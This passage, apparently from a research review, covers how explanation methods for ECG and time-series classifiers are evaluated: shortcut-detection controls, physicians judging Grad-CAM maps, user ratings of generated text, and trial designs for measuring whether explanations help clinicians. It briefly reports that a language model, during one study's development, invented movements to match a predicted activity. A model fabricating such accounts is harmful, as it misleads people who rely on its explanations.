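A network may ignore an inserted shortcut, just as it may ignore a planted pattern. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) paired five target sounds with background sounds during training. For four pairs, such as birds with wind and applause with laughter, the networks recognised the target less often when the background was missing. For dogs with a ticking clock, removing the clock made no significant difference, so the researchers treated that pair as a negative control. Counting it as a missed shortcut would penalise an explanation method for correctly finding no shortcut.

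The hidden shortcuts should also resemble real ones. A constant value in the first second of an ECG is obvious on a plot, but a slight difference between two devices' filters affects the whole trace and is almost invisible. A high success rate at finding the first kind would be weak evidence of success with the second.

### People using the explanations

Even a faithful explanation is useful only if people can act on it, and there is little evidence on whether they can. In *Usefulness of Heat Map Explanations for Deep-Learning-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis*, two practising physicians, neither described as a cardiologist, examined Grad-CAM maps without knowing the patients' sex. The maps were for a network that predicted sex with 74% accuracy, and they included 15 for normal ECGs that the network had classified with the greatest certainty.

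Neither physician could identify a feature that the maps consistently highlighted. They had expected the maps to mark the same part of every QRS complex, but the maps usually did not, and the physicians became less confident in the network. Because 93.3% of the maps for women were dark, compared with 60% for men, the physicians suggested that the network had learned patterns typical of men and labelled everyone else female.

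These interviews can show why maps confuse doctors, but not whether maps improve or harm their decisions. The loss of confidence might have been appropriate, since the network was wrong about a quarter of the time, although the researchers blame the maps.

Other studies collected ratings. *Generating Natural Language Explanations for Deep Time Series Classification Models* (Pourghasem, 2025), written for a master's degree, turned saliency scores for movement-sensor data into text, using either fixed templates or a language model. Each participant rated explanations for 12 recordings. Participants preferred the language model's text, and most found text combined with plots most helpful. But a preference for fluent text is not evidence of better understanding. During development, the language model sometimes treated saliency scores as sensor readings and described made-up movements to fit the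 predicted activity. Before the survey, Pourghasem added an instruction to prevent this.

*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Explainability for Multivariate Time Series* (2021) likewise asked users to rate their satisfaction with LIME and SHAP explanations, in this case of forecasts. A better measure of understanding is whether people can predict what the model will do. *INSIGHTS* (2026) tested this with a simple model that forecast a share price as its previous value plus noise. Participants studied six example forecasts, then answered four questions, each asking them to pick the model's forecast from three candidates. Someone guessing would get at least three right 11% of the time, so the test is more reliable for a group than for one person.

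Medical researchers increasingly recognise the gap. In the review of cardiology studies cited by *ECG-XPLAIM*, 37% compared their explanations with earlier literature, which tests whether explanations are plausible, not whether they are useful. *From signal to bedside* (Bhardwaj, Vasudev and Jayaraman, 2026) argues that the unreliability of ECG saliency maps is a problem for clinical decisions as well as a technical problem. *Artificial intelligence in pediatric arrhythmias* warns that an appealing heat map can lead doctors to accept a wrong diagnosis, and notes that regulators increasingly want trials showing that explanations make clinicians more accurate.

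*An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* has a suitable design for measuring the effect of explanations. Six ophthalmologists looked for signs of diabetic eye disease in photographs under three conditions: without AI, with the network's prediction and confidence, and with those plus boxes around the most important regions. Comparing the last two conditions isolates the effect of the boxes, provided the ophthalmologists don't improve with practice from one condition to the next.

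The same design would work for ECGs. Suppose cardiologists are right 80% of the time alone, 88% with the network's diagnosis, and still 88% when a saliency map is added to the diagnosis. If a study compared only the first and last conditions, the map would appear to have caused an improvement that came entirely from the diagnosis. Scoring the ECGs the network got wrong separately would show whether the map helps cardiologists catch the network's errors or makes them more likely to accept those errors.
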